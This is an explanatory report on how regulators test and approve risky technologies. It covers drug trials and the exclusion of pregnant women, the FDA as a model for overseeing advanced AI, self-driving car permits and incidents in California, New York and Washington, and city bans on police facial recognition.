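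Ordinary use of a drug often fails to supply the missing evidence. Sillis and colleagues interviewed 38 people from drug companies and their Belgian trade association about the reasons. One company had received about 90 reports of use during pregnancy in 2020, for a drug taken by roughly half a million patients worldwide. Another ran a pregnancy registry for five years without recording any pregnancies exposed to the drug. Doctors and patients are also more likely to report a bad outcome than a healthy baby, and the company rarely knows how many pregnant women took the drug, which it needs to calculate the rate of bad outcomes.

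This is a problem for anyone who hopes to replace trials with monitoring after release, because millions of uses provide no more information than a small trial if nobody records the outcomes.

### Estimating the harm from missing trials

*Sins of Omission* (Bilinski, Emanuel and Ciaranello, 2025) estimates how many people the missing trials hurt. It compares what happened with what probably would have happened if a company had first run a randomised trial in pregnant women, with 200 taking the drug and 200 in a comparison group. Such a trial can help by stopping people from taking a harmful drug or by persuading frightened patients to take a good one.

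For thalidomide, they assumed that about one exposed child in six would have a limb defect, so a trial with 200 treated women would have severely harmed about 33 children. The trial would also almost certainly have revealed the danger. If the drug had then never gone on sale, about 8,000 other children would have escaped harm, a net reduction of 7,967, or 99.6%.

The simple condition for a worthwhile trial, *r* > *n*/*N*, explains why the saving is so large. At one in six, 8,000 affected births correspond to about 48,000 exposed pregnancies. The 200 women in the trial are 0.4% of that number, so the trial does about 0.4% of the harm, and its result removes the rest. Bilinski and colleagues also tried other sizes:

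| Women given thalidomide in the trial | Children harmed in the trial | Net number of children spared |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 7,992 |
| 200 | 33 | 7,967 |
| 1,000 | 167 | 7,833 |

The smallest trial does best if two children with such a rare and severe defect would be enough to stop the drug. If officials had required a statistically significant difference between the groups, a 50-woman trial would have had a 6% chance of failing to find one, and the expected saving would have fallen to 7,476.

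Thalidomide is an easy case, since hardly any drug is as dangerous and a modern regulator would have reacted sooner. COVID-19 vaccines are more typical. Of 90 vaccine trials between May and October 2020, 88 excluded pregnant women. The FDA authorised the first vaccines that December without ruling out their use in pregnancy, but the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention didn't recommend them to pregnant women until August 2021. Pregnant women were less likely to get vaccinated than other women of the same age in the same state. If a trial had closed that gap, there would have been 71 fewer deaths of mothers and 139 fewer stillbirths between March and November 2021, according to the model, or about a fifth of those attributed to COVID-19 in the United States.

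The formula for total harm leaves out deaths like these, because they came from people not using the vaccine. A regulator who looked only at side effects would have overlooked the harm caused by the lack of trials.

The estimate depends heavily on whether good trial results would have changed people's minds. Some women would presumably have refused the vaccine anyway. Bilinski and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that pregnant women were more likely to get a flu vaccine in 2019, and later COVID-19 boosters, than the women they used for comparison. They describe their results as illustrations rather than precise estimates.

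They could also be accused of choosing their examples with hindsight, so they asked what a planner could have expected before knowing how a drug would turn out. A trial that vaccinated 1,000 women would expose only those women to an unknown danger. Without a trial, 37,000 would be exposed if even 1% of the women having babies in a year got vaccinated before anyone noticed a side effect. This comparison is more convincing than the count of lives saved because it holds whether the vaccine turns out to be good or bad.

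### Dolutegravir and the four births

Dolutegravir is an HIV drug that works better than many older treatments and has fewer side effects. In 2016 Botswana became one of the first countries to offer it to all adults with HIV. Researchers there were already recording births to check an older drug, efavirenz, and they added dolutegravir to the study.

In May 2018 the World Health Organization was about to recommend dolutegravir for most people with HIV. The researchers agreed to look at their results early, more than a year before the planned analysis. They found four babies with neural tube defects, which are serious malformations of the brain or spine, among 426 whose mothers had been taking dolutegravir when they conceived. Mofenson, Pozniak and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing responses to drug safety signals in pregnancy*, give the rates:

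| Mother's treatment | Babies with a neural tube defect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dolutegravir at conception | 0.94% | 0.37% to 2.4% |
| Any other HIV treatment at conception | 0.12% | 0.07% to 0.21% |
| Efavirenz at conception | 0.05% | 0.02% to 0.15% |
| Dolutegravir started during pregnancy | 0.00% | 0.00% to 0.13% |
| None, because she did not have HIV | 0.09% | 0.07% to 0.12% |

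The absence of cases among women who started dolutegravir later was little comfort, because the neural tube closes about four weeks after conception. The result for the first group was also hard to dismiss, because if the true rate were 0.1%, four or more cases in 426 births would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 times. But researchers check many drugs for many kinds of defect, so they should expect an occasional fluke of this size.

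The World Health Organization warned against giving dolutegravir to women who might conceive, and many countries refused it to women of childbearing age. Women living with HIV objected that they should be able to weigh the risk for themselves. Taking efavirenz instead also carried risks, because it is harder to tolerate and suppresses the virus more slowly. A woman who took it might be more likely to become seriously ill or to pass HIV to her baby.

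The Botswana researchers kept counting and had found 5 cases in 1,683 births (0.30%) by 2019 and 7 in 3,591 (0.19%) by 2020. These totals overstate the drug's risk because they include the four cases that caused the alarm. The roughly 3,165 births after the first 426 included three cases, just under 0.1%, which is about the rate in women without HIV. The World Health Organization reversed its advice in 2019 and recommended dolutegravir for women too, but women continued to receive it less often than men.

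Bilinski and colleagues estimate that the scare caused 3,228 extra deaths. About 14 million women aged 15 to 49 were taking HIV drugs, and their use of dolutegravir was 26.2 percentage points lower than expected from the trend among men. Taking dolutegravir instead of an older drug lowers the chance of death by 0.088 percentage points. Multiplying these three numbers gives 3,228. The estimate is extrapolated from a survey sample in which the same method gives only 16 extra deaths, so the true figure could be quite different.

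The usual kind of trial probably wouldn't have prevented the scare either. With 200 women in each group, it would have had less than a 1% chance of detecting a rise in neural tube defects to 1%. Even if no defects had appeared among the 200 women given the drug, the rule of three would only have put the rate below 1.5%, or 15 times the normal rate. A trial with 1,000 women in each group would have had an 83% chance of detecting the rise. According to Mofenson and colleagues, ruling out a threefold increase in such a rare defect takes at least 2,000 pregnancies exposed around conception.

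A trial before approval could have checked the dose and looked for common problems, but only a large and careful count after approval could settle whether dolutegravir raised the risk of neural tube defects. That count needed women who had conceived while taking the drug. If every country had stopped giving it to women at the first warning, the evidence that cleared it would have arrived more slowly or not at all.

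### When stopping a trial is right

Some trials injure people badly. In March 2006 a research unit in London gave six healthy men a dose of TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. The dose was one five-hundredth of the amount that had seemed safe in animals. All six had a violent immune reaction within about 90 minutes, and several of their organs began to fail. They all survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

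Staff had started the men's infusions about ten minutes apart, so all six had received the drug before the first became seriously ill. If they had waited a day after the first man, the trial would have produced the same warning and injured one person instead of six.

In a trial in Rennes, France, the harm appeared more slowly. In January 2016, a volunteer who had taken several daily doses of an experimental drug called BIA 10-2474 fell ill and went to hospital. The next morning, staff gave another dose to the five other men in the group. The first man to fall ill died a week later, and four of the others developed neurological symptoms.

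These cases show why someone outside the company needs the power to stop a trial. Once a volunteer has had a severe reaction, the next dose may add a lot of danger and very little information. A hold can also force a company to redesign a trial so that it learns the same thing with less harm, for example by spacing out the first few doses. A hold applies to a particular trial, and the FDA can lift it when the company fixes the problem. The 1977 guideline was much blunter, because it kept millions of women out of early trials of every drug, however well the trials were designed.

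A further objection to trials in pregnancy is that the mother can consent to the risk but the child can't. In the hypothetical thalidomide trial, 33 children would have had severe defects so that thousands of strangers' children could be healthy. Someone who thinks it wrong to impose that risk on a child won't be persuaded by these numbers alone. But a doctor also exposes the child to risk without its consent by prescribing the mother an untested drug or advising her to stop a drug she needs. Excluding pregnant women from trials therefore doesn't remove the ethical problem, and it may leave the child worse off.

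Researchers can at least lower the risk before they test a drug on pregnant women. Mofenson and colleagues would first test it on adults who aren't pregnant, to find the right dose and rule out serious problems. They would then run small studies in pregnancy before the drug is approved, rather than years later. Animal tests help, but they have been wrong in both directions. They failed to reveal the danger of thalidomide, and efavirenz caused malformations in monkeys but has shown no such effect in many years of use by pregnant women.

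### Drug approval as a model for AI

At a congressional hearing in 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a regulator like the FDA to review AI systems before large-scale release. Carpenter and Ezell examined how well the comparison holds for the most advanced models. They think drug approval works because of several conditions that people rarely notice, and that AI doesn't yet meet most of them.

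One condition is that the product stays the same. The women in Botswana who took dolutegravir all took the same molecule, so researchers could combine their results. Developers and customers can alter an AI model by training it further or connecting it to new tools, so researchers may learn little about the next version from testing the current one. A regulator would have to decide how much a model can change before it counts as a new product.

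Drug regulators also have a good idea of which harms to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for instance, and doctors know how to measure the damage and what it leads to. Nobody has a comparable list of harms for advanced AI, let alone estimates of their probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that banks undergo, which can only cover disasters that somebody has thought of. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis didn't include a steep enough fall in house prices.

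A third difficulty is enforcement. A company can hardly run a human trial in secret, because trials involve hospitals, ethics boards and patients, but an AI developer can test a model on its own computers and keep the results to itself. A regulator could monitor the huge data centres needed to train the largest models, though this would help less if training became cheap enough for small companies.

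Drug regulators also pay little attention to danger before release. A drug that fails its trials goes unused, and few people would steal it. Carpenter and Ezell share METR's worry that thieves could copy an unreleased AI model, and they raise the possibility of requiring approval before a large training run. This check would come earlier than in drug development, where companies need an investigational application only when they want to test on people.

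Even where the comparison between drugs and AI systems works, the exclusion of pregnant women from drug trials shows that an approval can mean little for people the trials left out. Drug regulators at least rely on doctors to decide who should take an approved drug. A general-purpose chatbot has no prescriber, and its users include children, people in crisis and many others whom pre-release tests might not have covered. Regulators who copied the FDA's approval system would need to state whom the tests included and what happens to everyone else.

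The objections are much weaker for narrow medical products, such as therapy chatbots, than for catastrophic risks. Researchers can recruit patients for a trial of these products and count harms that doctors already recognise.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval for advanced AI. American drug law began in 1906 with powers to inspect and remove products already on sale. It added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof that a drug works only in 1962. They suggest that AI regulators could likewise start with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports, and use what they learn to build a stricter system. But they acknowledge that the worst AI accidents could be hard to recover from, in which case strict rules would have to come first.

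## Self-driving car permits in California, New York and Washington, DC

Road tests of self-driving cars involve pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers who, unlike participants in a drug trial, haven't agreed to take part, so governments have good reason to control the cars while companies are still testing them. American governments do this in very different ways. California offers companies a route from supervised tests to a driverless taxi service. New York City and Washington, DC have insisted on a person in the car, which limits what anyone there can learn about driverless cars.

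### California's three steps

California's current rules date from 28 April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test with a safety driver and then without a driver before it can apply to deploy its vehicles. Light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase. Heavy vehicles must complete 500,000, up to 400,000 of which can be driven outside the state.

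Before the first road test, the company has to try the car under controlled conditions that resemble those on the roads it will use. The company also needs $5 million of insurance or equivalent cover. The safety driver must sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and be able to take over immediately.

In the second phase nobody sits at the wheel, so the California DMV adds requirements. The car must have a communication link to remote staff who can help it, and the manufacturer must give police and firefighters instructions for stopping it and getting passengers out. Since July 2026, makers of light vehicles have also had to certify that their staff will answer emergency officials within 30 seconds and that they can order the fleet out of an emergency zone within two minutes.

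In the third step, the company submits its mileage, crash reports and other test data. The department grants a deployment permit if it is satisfied that the cars don't pose an "unreasonable risk". The regulations don't define this as a particular crash rate or require the test miles to be free of crashes. A robotaxi company then needs separate approval from the state's utilities commission (Inside Global Tech), which can take months. Waymo applied in January 2026 to extend its driverless service to more of the state, and the commission approved its updated passenger safety plan on 14 August (CPUC 2026).

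At every step the company must also describe its safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. The safety case must cover cybersecurity and the AI itself as well as mechanical failures, and the department can ask outside experts to review it. Unlike a mileage total, it requires the company to explain why it expects the car to cope with situations it hasn't encountered yet. The weakness is that the company writes the safety case itself and can ask to keep parts of it from the public as confidential business information.

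Companies must send in monthly data during testing, including their mileage and every instance of hard braking on faster roads. Hard braking means slowing by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) at a rate above 5 metres per second squared. The company must report what the car's software identified as the reason for braking, and one permitted answer is "no recognized object". These reports should be useful because a car brakes for phantom objects far more often than it crashes, so a regulator can spot a problem before anyone gets hurt.

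A company that already has a deployment permit faces lighter requirements when it wants to expand. To add a new area or type of road, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 mph, it needs another 25,000 test miles in a light vehicle. California DMV rules let it drive all of them with a safety driver, so it could take its driverless service onto a new type of road without any driverless testing there, unless the department asked for more.

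### What 50,000 miles can prove

If a car finishes its 50,000 miles without a crash, the rule of three implies that its true crash rate is probably below 3 in 50,000 miles, or about one every 17,000 miles, which would be terrible for a human driver. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, put the US rate at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 526,000 miles. A car that crashed ten times as often as people do would still have a 39% chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash, and one that crashed 30 times as often would have about a 6% chance.

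Deaths are much rarer than crashes, so they take much longer to measure. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a single event to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse than human drivers:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

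The mileage figure for deaths is 5,500 times California's minimum. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would together need 12.5 years to reach that figure.

Driving 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody died. A fleet as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, and would have only a 5% chance of finishing with none. A fleet that was 80% safer would still have a 45% chance of at least one death. Measuring a fleet's death rate to within 20% would take billions of miles, and by then the company would have changed the software many times. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies can't prove their cars safe by test-driving alone, and that regulators would have to accept some uncertainty when the public started using the cars.

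California's minimum of 50,000 test miles is useful mainly for catching common faults. If a car does something dangerous once every 10,000 miles on average, there is a 99.3% chance that it will happen at least once during the test. If the fault appears once in a million miles, the chance is only about 5%. The test can therefore show that a car isn't ready, but it is too short to establish that a car is safer than a human driver.

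Once a company has permission to deploy, evidence about safety accumulates much faster. Waymo now provides more than half a million trips a week on surface streets. If an average trip is 5 miles, which is only a guess, its cars cover 50,000 miles in less than four hours and 275 million in about two years. California's permit system makes sense if the state uses this evidence instead of treating the permit as proof that the car is safe.

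### What a safety driver hides

Another limitation is that supervised tests, however many miles they cover, only measure how safe the car is with a trained person ready to correct it. When the safety driver takes over, nobody finds out what the car would have done. The company can simulate the next few seconds, but the result depends on its assumptions about how the car and everyone around it would have behaved. California therefore requires companies to report every takeover caused by a system failure, even if the simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened.

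Takeovers aren't a reliable measure of the car's ability either. A nervous driver will intervene too often and a trusting one too late, so two companies with equally good cars could report very different numbers of takeovers.

Some problems hardly arise with a safety driver on board. If the car stops in the middle of the road, the driver can move it, whereas a driverless car might block a fire engine until someone arrives to move it. California therefore requires monthly reports of stranded cars only from companies doing driverless tests. A company's safety case for a supervised test there can also leave out remote assistance, misuse by passengers and encounters with emergency crews. A company has to get all of these right before it removes the driver, but supervised testing provides little evidence about them.

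On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over, as its designers intended after some collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

A safety driver would almost certainly have kept the car still, so in a supervised test the same software fault would have done no further damage, and the company might never have noticed it.

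On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing but left its permit for supervised testing in place. The department's main reasons were that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Officials said the video Cruise first showed them ended before the dragging began. Cruise said it had shown them the whole recording. Cruise soon took its driverless cars off the road nationwide and recalled 950 of them to change how they behaved after a crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

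The dispute over the video is as important as the software fault. Deployment can produce evidence that no test could, but the regulator usually has to get it from the company, which has a lot to lose. Under the 2026 rules, misrepresenting safety information is still grounds for immediate suspension. Companies must also keep sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before any collision for three years. That wouldn't necessarily have settled the argument about Cruise, because the dragging happened after the collision. The DMV can ask for more footage, but it has to know that more exists.

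### The test that killed Elaine Herzberg

A safety driver may also fail to prevent a crash. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver aboard hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. Janků cites the crash as an argument for regulating AI before release.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, published its findings in 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which should have been plenty of time to stop. But the software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and with each switch it started predicting her path from scratch. Its designers hadn't accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When the software finally detected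 an emergency, it waited a second before acting, because Uber had added a delay to prevent braking for false alarms. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking system.

That left the safety driver, who had been watching a television show on a phone. Investigators named this distraction as the probable cause but also blamed Uber's poor safety procedures. A few months earlier, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely checked whether they were paying attention. People are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, so the distraction was easy to foresee.

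The investigators also criticised Arizona for supervising the tests too little. Uber had launched a service in San Francisco without a testing permit, and California cancelled the registrations of its 16 cars. In December 2016, Uber moved cars to Arizona, which required no special permit and welcomed them. California's strict rule therefore helped to move the tests to a state with hardly any rules, which suggests that a strict local rule may not keep people safe.

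A complete ban on road tests would have saved Herzberg's life. A second person in the car, an alarm that sounded when the driver looked away, or Volvo's own emergency brake might well have saved her too. Uber could have taken any of these three precautions and still learned nearly as much. The test was also a poor way to learn, because the engineers could have used a dummy on a closed track to discover that the car failed to recognize people crossing in the middle of a road. The London antibody trial had a similar flaw, since researchers dosed six men within an hour or so when dosing one would have been enough.

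Herzberg's death also shows that banning driverless cars doesn't remove the danger from tests. Uber's car had a person at the wheel throughout, so it would have complied with a rule requiring one.

### Waymo's record on city streets

Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's cars with human drivers in a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The paper covers 56.7 million miles that the cars drove with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. That is more than a thousand times California's minimum mileage for a testing phase.

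One study compared the crashes that Waymo had reported to the federal government with police records of crashes by human drivers in the same areas. To make the comparison fairer, the study left freeways out of the human figures, because Waymo's driverless miles were on surface streets. It also adjusted for minor injuries that people never report to the police, and for the greater share of time that Waymo's cars spend in busy districts, where crashes are more common.

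Waymo had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death than the human benchmark. The reductions in crashes that injured particular groups were also large:

| Type of injury crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Involving a pedestrian | 92% |
| Involving a cyclist | 82% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 82% |
| Between vehicles at a junction | 96% |

The company's staff did the analysis, and the adjustments are debatable, but modest errors in the benchmark wouldn't turn reductions of this size into increases. The estimate for serious injuries is less precise because there were few of them. Its 95% confidence interval is a reduction of 39% to 99%.

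The study covers too few miles to show whether the cars prevent deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles, and this distance is about a fifth of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock said were needed. Deaths and serious injuries have some of the same causes, so the results for injuries are encouraging, but a rare fault could kill people without changing the injury figures much.

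Most of this evidence would not exist if California and Arizona had banned deployment until someone produced it. A small fleet of test cars could not have covered the distance in a reasonable time, and supervised miles would not have shown how the cars perform without a human supervisor. But the evidence applies only to the conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo didn't open freeway rides to the public until November 2025, ten months after the study's data ended.

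### The freeway ban of November 2026

Waymo stopped the freeway service in May 2026, within about six months of its launch, after several cars drove into sections of freeway closed for construction. The company recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the service's return on 29 July.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The California DMV barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state from 11 November. It said that Waymo's cars kept entering work zones where people were present, despite an earlier DMV restriction and changes Waymo had made after incidents in May (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone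 incursions*).

Waymo said that the incidents on US 101 caused no injuries or collisions, but the DMV could act without either. It must normally give 30 days' notice before restricting a deployment permit, though it can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood that someone will suffer a severe injury before it can finish investigating. The company has five days to ask for a hearing, and the department must hold one within 21 days of the request. The ban stays in force in the meantime.

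The department was sensible to act on near misses. When a car drives among construction workers without hitting anyone, that is luck, and the department would have learned little more about whether the fault existed by waiting for an injury.

The ban covers testing as well as taxi rides. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that it applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its permit for driverless testing. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* describes a broader restriction on operating or testing autonomous vehicles on freeways. But the department's spokesperson referred to driverless vehicles, and Waymo told the Associated Press that it was "continuing freeway testing with trained autonomous specialists behind the wheel", according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).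 On freeways, California has in effect returned Waymo to the first of the three steps.

The order covers driverless tests as well as taxi rides, but it allows tests with someone ready to take the wheel. If it had covered only taxi rides, Waymo could have run driverless tests with the same cars on the same freeways, which would have been just as dangerous to the workers. Allowing supervised tests gives Waymo a way to show on a California freeway that it has fixed the problem.

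It also loses less information than a ban on driverless testing usually would, because tests with a safety driver can still reveal this type of fault. A safety driver can see the car heading for a row of cones and stop it, and the takeover shows that the software made a mistake. The Cruise fault, by contrast, appeared only because nobody was in the driver's seat.

Waymo still has several ways to gather evidence:

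- It can send supervised cars to freeway roadworks in California and other states.
- Its driverless cars still meet roadworks on surface streets, although traffic there is slower and the layouts differ.
- It can build mock closures on a private track, where it doesn't need a permit because the permits apply to public roads.
- It can replay the November incidents in simulation and vary the position of the cones, signs and workers.

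Ordinary driving would be a slow way to test a fix. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supervised car meets a confusing freeway closure once every 10,000 miles. To show with 95% confidence that it mishandles fewer than 1% of them, it would have to handle about 300 in a row correctly, which would take 3 million miles. But roadworks are usually planned, so Waymo can seek them out. Ten cars that each visited a different closure every night would get through 300 closures in a month.

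Even that might not be enough. If the driverless fleet met 100 such closures a day, an error rate of 1% would put an average of one car a day in a work zone. Showing convincingly that the rate was much lower would take thousands of encounters, many of which would probably have to be simulated. The department accepts simulation as evidence when a company wants to expand its service, but a simulation that leaves out the unusual features of real roadworks could give false reassurance.

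The supervised tests also won't show what a driverless car does after a mistake. If the car enters a work zone, a safety driver can steer it out, but a driverless car has to stop or find its own way out among people and machinery, perhaps with advice from staff watching through its cameras. Waymo can rehearse this on a track, but it won't know how well it works on real freeways until the DMV lets driverless cars back on them.

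The ban has no set end date and will last until Waymo satisfies the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The regulations require the DMV to lift a restriction once it is satisfied, but they don't specify how many miles or successful encounters this takes. A flexible standard is probably right for such a specific fault, but it would be more convincing if the DMV published the evidence it relied on, especially since the corrections made after May didn't prevent the incidents in November. There were no reports by early December 2026 that the ban had ended.

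Waymo has suspended its commercial freeway rides in other states too, so the order has had a wider effect than California could have imposed. Some passengers will take slower routes on city streets, and others will use a car with a human driver. The benefit to road workers in coned-off areas is fairly clear, but whether the suspension reduces total harm depends on how Waymo's freeway driving compares with a person's, and the published crash study doesn't cover freeways.

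### New York and Washington

New York City gave Waymo its first permit in August 2025. The permit allowed up to eight cars, each with a safety driver, in parts of Manhattan and Brooklyn. The permits lapsed on 31 March 2026, and the tests stopped. State law required a person at the wheel, so Waymo could not have moved on to driverless tests however well the cars did.

| Place | Supervised tests | Driverless tests | Driverless taxis |
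|---|---|---|---|
| California | Allowed with a permit | Allowed after 50,000 supervised miles | Allowed after 50,000 driverless miles, but Waymo can't use freeways |
| New York City | Eight cars until 31 March 2026 | Not allowed during the tests | Not allowed during the tests |
| Washington, DC | Allowed with a person aboard | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Testing eight cars provides little evidence about rare accidents. If each drove 100 miles a day, they would have covered about 175,000 miles in seven months. At the national rate, human drivers would average a third of a reported crash over that distance. Ordinary drivers would therefore probably have had no reported crashes either, and a single crash would not have proved that the cars were dangerous.

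The tests were more useful for learning how the software handled city conditions such as double-parked vans, dense crowds and a New York winter. Takeovers by the human driver would have shown engineers the worst problems. But the tests could not show how the car behaves when nobody is there to help, which matters most for a future taxi service.

Washington allows testing only with a person aboard. The city's transport department was supposed to study how to allow deployment, but the study ran years late. CBS News listed Washington among the cities where Waymo hoped to start offering rides soon.

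California also keeps a company's driverless taxis off the road until it has a deployment permit, but the company knows what it must do to apply for one, and each test mile brings it closer. In Washington, no rule links testing to approval, so a company could drive a million supervised miles without getting any closer to a decision. Those tests still expose the public to some risk, but the city may get very little in return.

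New York and Washington have good reason not to repeat the whole testing process. Waymo has already driven tens of millions of miles elsewhere, and cars must handle pedestrians and traffic lights in mostly the same way everywhere. Waiting also lets other cities bear the risk of early mistakes. But testing elsewhere doesn't cover every local condition. San Francisco has no snow, and few places have as many motorcades as Washington. A short driverless trial in a small area could test these conditions, as long as the company had already shown elsewhere that the car was safe in general.

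The strategy also depends on another city going first. If every city had waited for evidence from other cities, New York would have no crash study to read.

### People who never agreed to the test

Many people object that road tests are experiments on the public. Robotaxi passengers choose to ride and safety drivers are paid, but Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian killed by an Uber test car in 2018, had neither agreed to take part nor been paid. Medical researchers who gave a stranger an experimental treatment without asking would lose their jobs and possibly go to prison, even if the treatment worked.

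Californian law doesn't require companies to get consent from everyone on a public road, which would be impossible. Before driverless testing or deployment, a company has to tell the local authorities which roads it will use and when, but the state's regulations don't require them to agree. Emergency officials can temporarily order the cars out of an area. A resident who doesn't want the cars in the neighbourhood has to persuade state politicians to change the rules.

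One answer is that nobody consents to other drivers either. Learners practise on public roads, and pedestrians have to put up with the danger. If a test car is no more dangerous than the average driver, it seems odd to object to it more strongly than to a learner. But test cars often carry nobody who needs to travel, so they add traffic instead of replacing it. And a company can't know that its car is as safe as the average driver until it has done a lot of testing.

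A short trial at least poses little risk. If a car injured people ten times as often as human drivers do, it would cause about 0.4 reported injuries on average in 50,000 miles, based on Kalra and Paddock's national figure. An attentive safety driver should reduce that number. If the same car went into service without a test and drove 100 million miles, it would cause about 770 injuries, and the people it hurt wouldn't have agreed to the risk either.

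The other main reply is that delay leads to more deaths. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Kalra and David Groves of RAND, compared allowing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. It tested many assumptions about how quickly people would adopt the cars and how quickly the technology would improve. In most cases the earlier start saved more lives, and over several decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands. A car that is only slightly safer prevents few deaths at first, but the deaths it could have prevented add up over years of waiting, and the cars can improve faster once they are in use.

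This is a strong argument against demanding near-perfection, but a weaker one for any particular release, because it assumes the cars are already safer than human drivers. A crash-free test of 50,000 miles wouldn't show a regulator whether that was true. If the cars were 10% more dangerous, releasing them early would cause more deaths until they improved, and a few shocking crashes might turn the public against a technology that would eventually have saved many more lives.

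As with the children in the hypothetical thalidomide trial, saving lives overall doesn't fully answer the moral complaint. But a government can limit the extra danger that a test imposes on any one person by requiring closed-track tests first, alert safety drivers and a quick stop when something goes wrong. Uber could have taken all these precautions in Tempe and learned just as much, so the need for data can't justify the risk to Herzberg.

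## City bans on police facial recognition and British police trials

People who walk past a police facial recognition camera, like people near a self-driving car, haven't agreed to take part in a test, but they face different risks. A false match can lead officers to stop or arrest the wrong person, and some people object to being scanned even when the software is accurate. San Francisco and several other American cities responded by banning their police from having the technology. Police in London and South Wales tested it on real crowds and now use it regularly.

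Police use facial recognition in two main ways. Live facial recognition software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alerts officers to possible matches. In retrospective facial recognition, an officer searches a database of photographs for a face that matches a picture of an unknown suspect, such as an image from a shop's security camera.

### What San Francisco's ban covers

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first major American city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition. The ordinance, San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019), makes it unlawful for a department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology or any information obtained from it. Its definition of facial recognition covers any automated or semi-automated process that helps to identify or verify a person by their face.

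This law bars the city's police from testing facial recognition as well as deploying it. To run a trial, officers would have to obtain the software, keep it for the length of the trial and use it, and each of these would break the law. A free loan would presumably count as obtaining it. The ordinance has no exception for research and applies no matter whose faces the software scans, so officers could not legally test it even on each other.

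San Francisco's ban applies only to city departments, so it wouldn't stop a university or a company from running its own test in the city. But the police couldn't ask for the matches, and a cautious city lawyer might tell them not to accept even a table of error rates, because the ordinance covers "any information" from the technology.

The district attorney and the sheriff can exempt their investigations and prosecutions from the ban by certifying in writing that they need a technology. The ban also doesn't cover federally regulated parts of the airport and port. A department may keep information it receives by accident, as long as it didn't ask for the information and it logs the incident. Under the original ban, city staff could have broken the law by carrying an ordinary smartphone. San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (2019),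 an amendment passed that December, lets departments own devices with built-in face recognition if they can't remove the function and don't use it.

The ban was still in the San Francisco Administrative Code in late 2025, and COIT's *Airport* (2026), a policy from the city's technology committee, shows that the city was applying the same chapter to licence plate readers in February 2026. Voters loosened the chapter in 2024, but not for facial recognition. The police can now use other new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for approval, and can continue afterwards unless the Board of Supervisors votes against it. This resembles a trial period, except that the clause doesn't require the police to measure how well the technology works.

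Boston passed a similar ban in 2020, but its police can use a match that another agency made as evidence in a specific criminal case, provided nobody in the city's government asked for it. New Orleans also passed a ban in 2020 but gave it up less than two years later.

### What a ban leaves unmeasured

City bans on police use of facial recognition don't stop laboratory tests of the technology. NIST invites developers to submit their algorithms and runs them on large collections of photographs, such as mugshots and visa pictures. In 2019 it published results for 189 algorithms tested on about 18 million photographs. In tests of whether two photographs showed the same person, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

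But photographs can't show what officers do with a match. They might arrest someone based on the software alone, or they might find that the suspect was in another country at the time. British police had the same problem. According to *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, a summary on a police science website, they knew from NIST's work that their algorithm performed well, but wanted to understand how it performed where they used it.

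When a city's ban on police facial recognition works, the technology leads to few local stops or arrests to measure, but it also harms few people there. This lack of evidence matters more when officers get around the ban.

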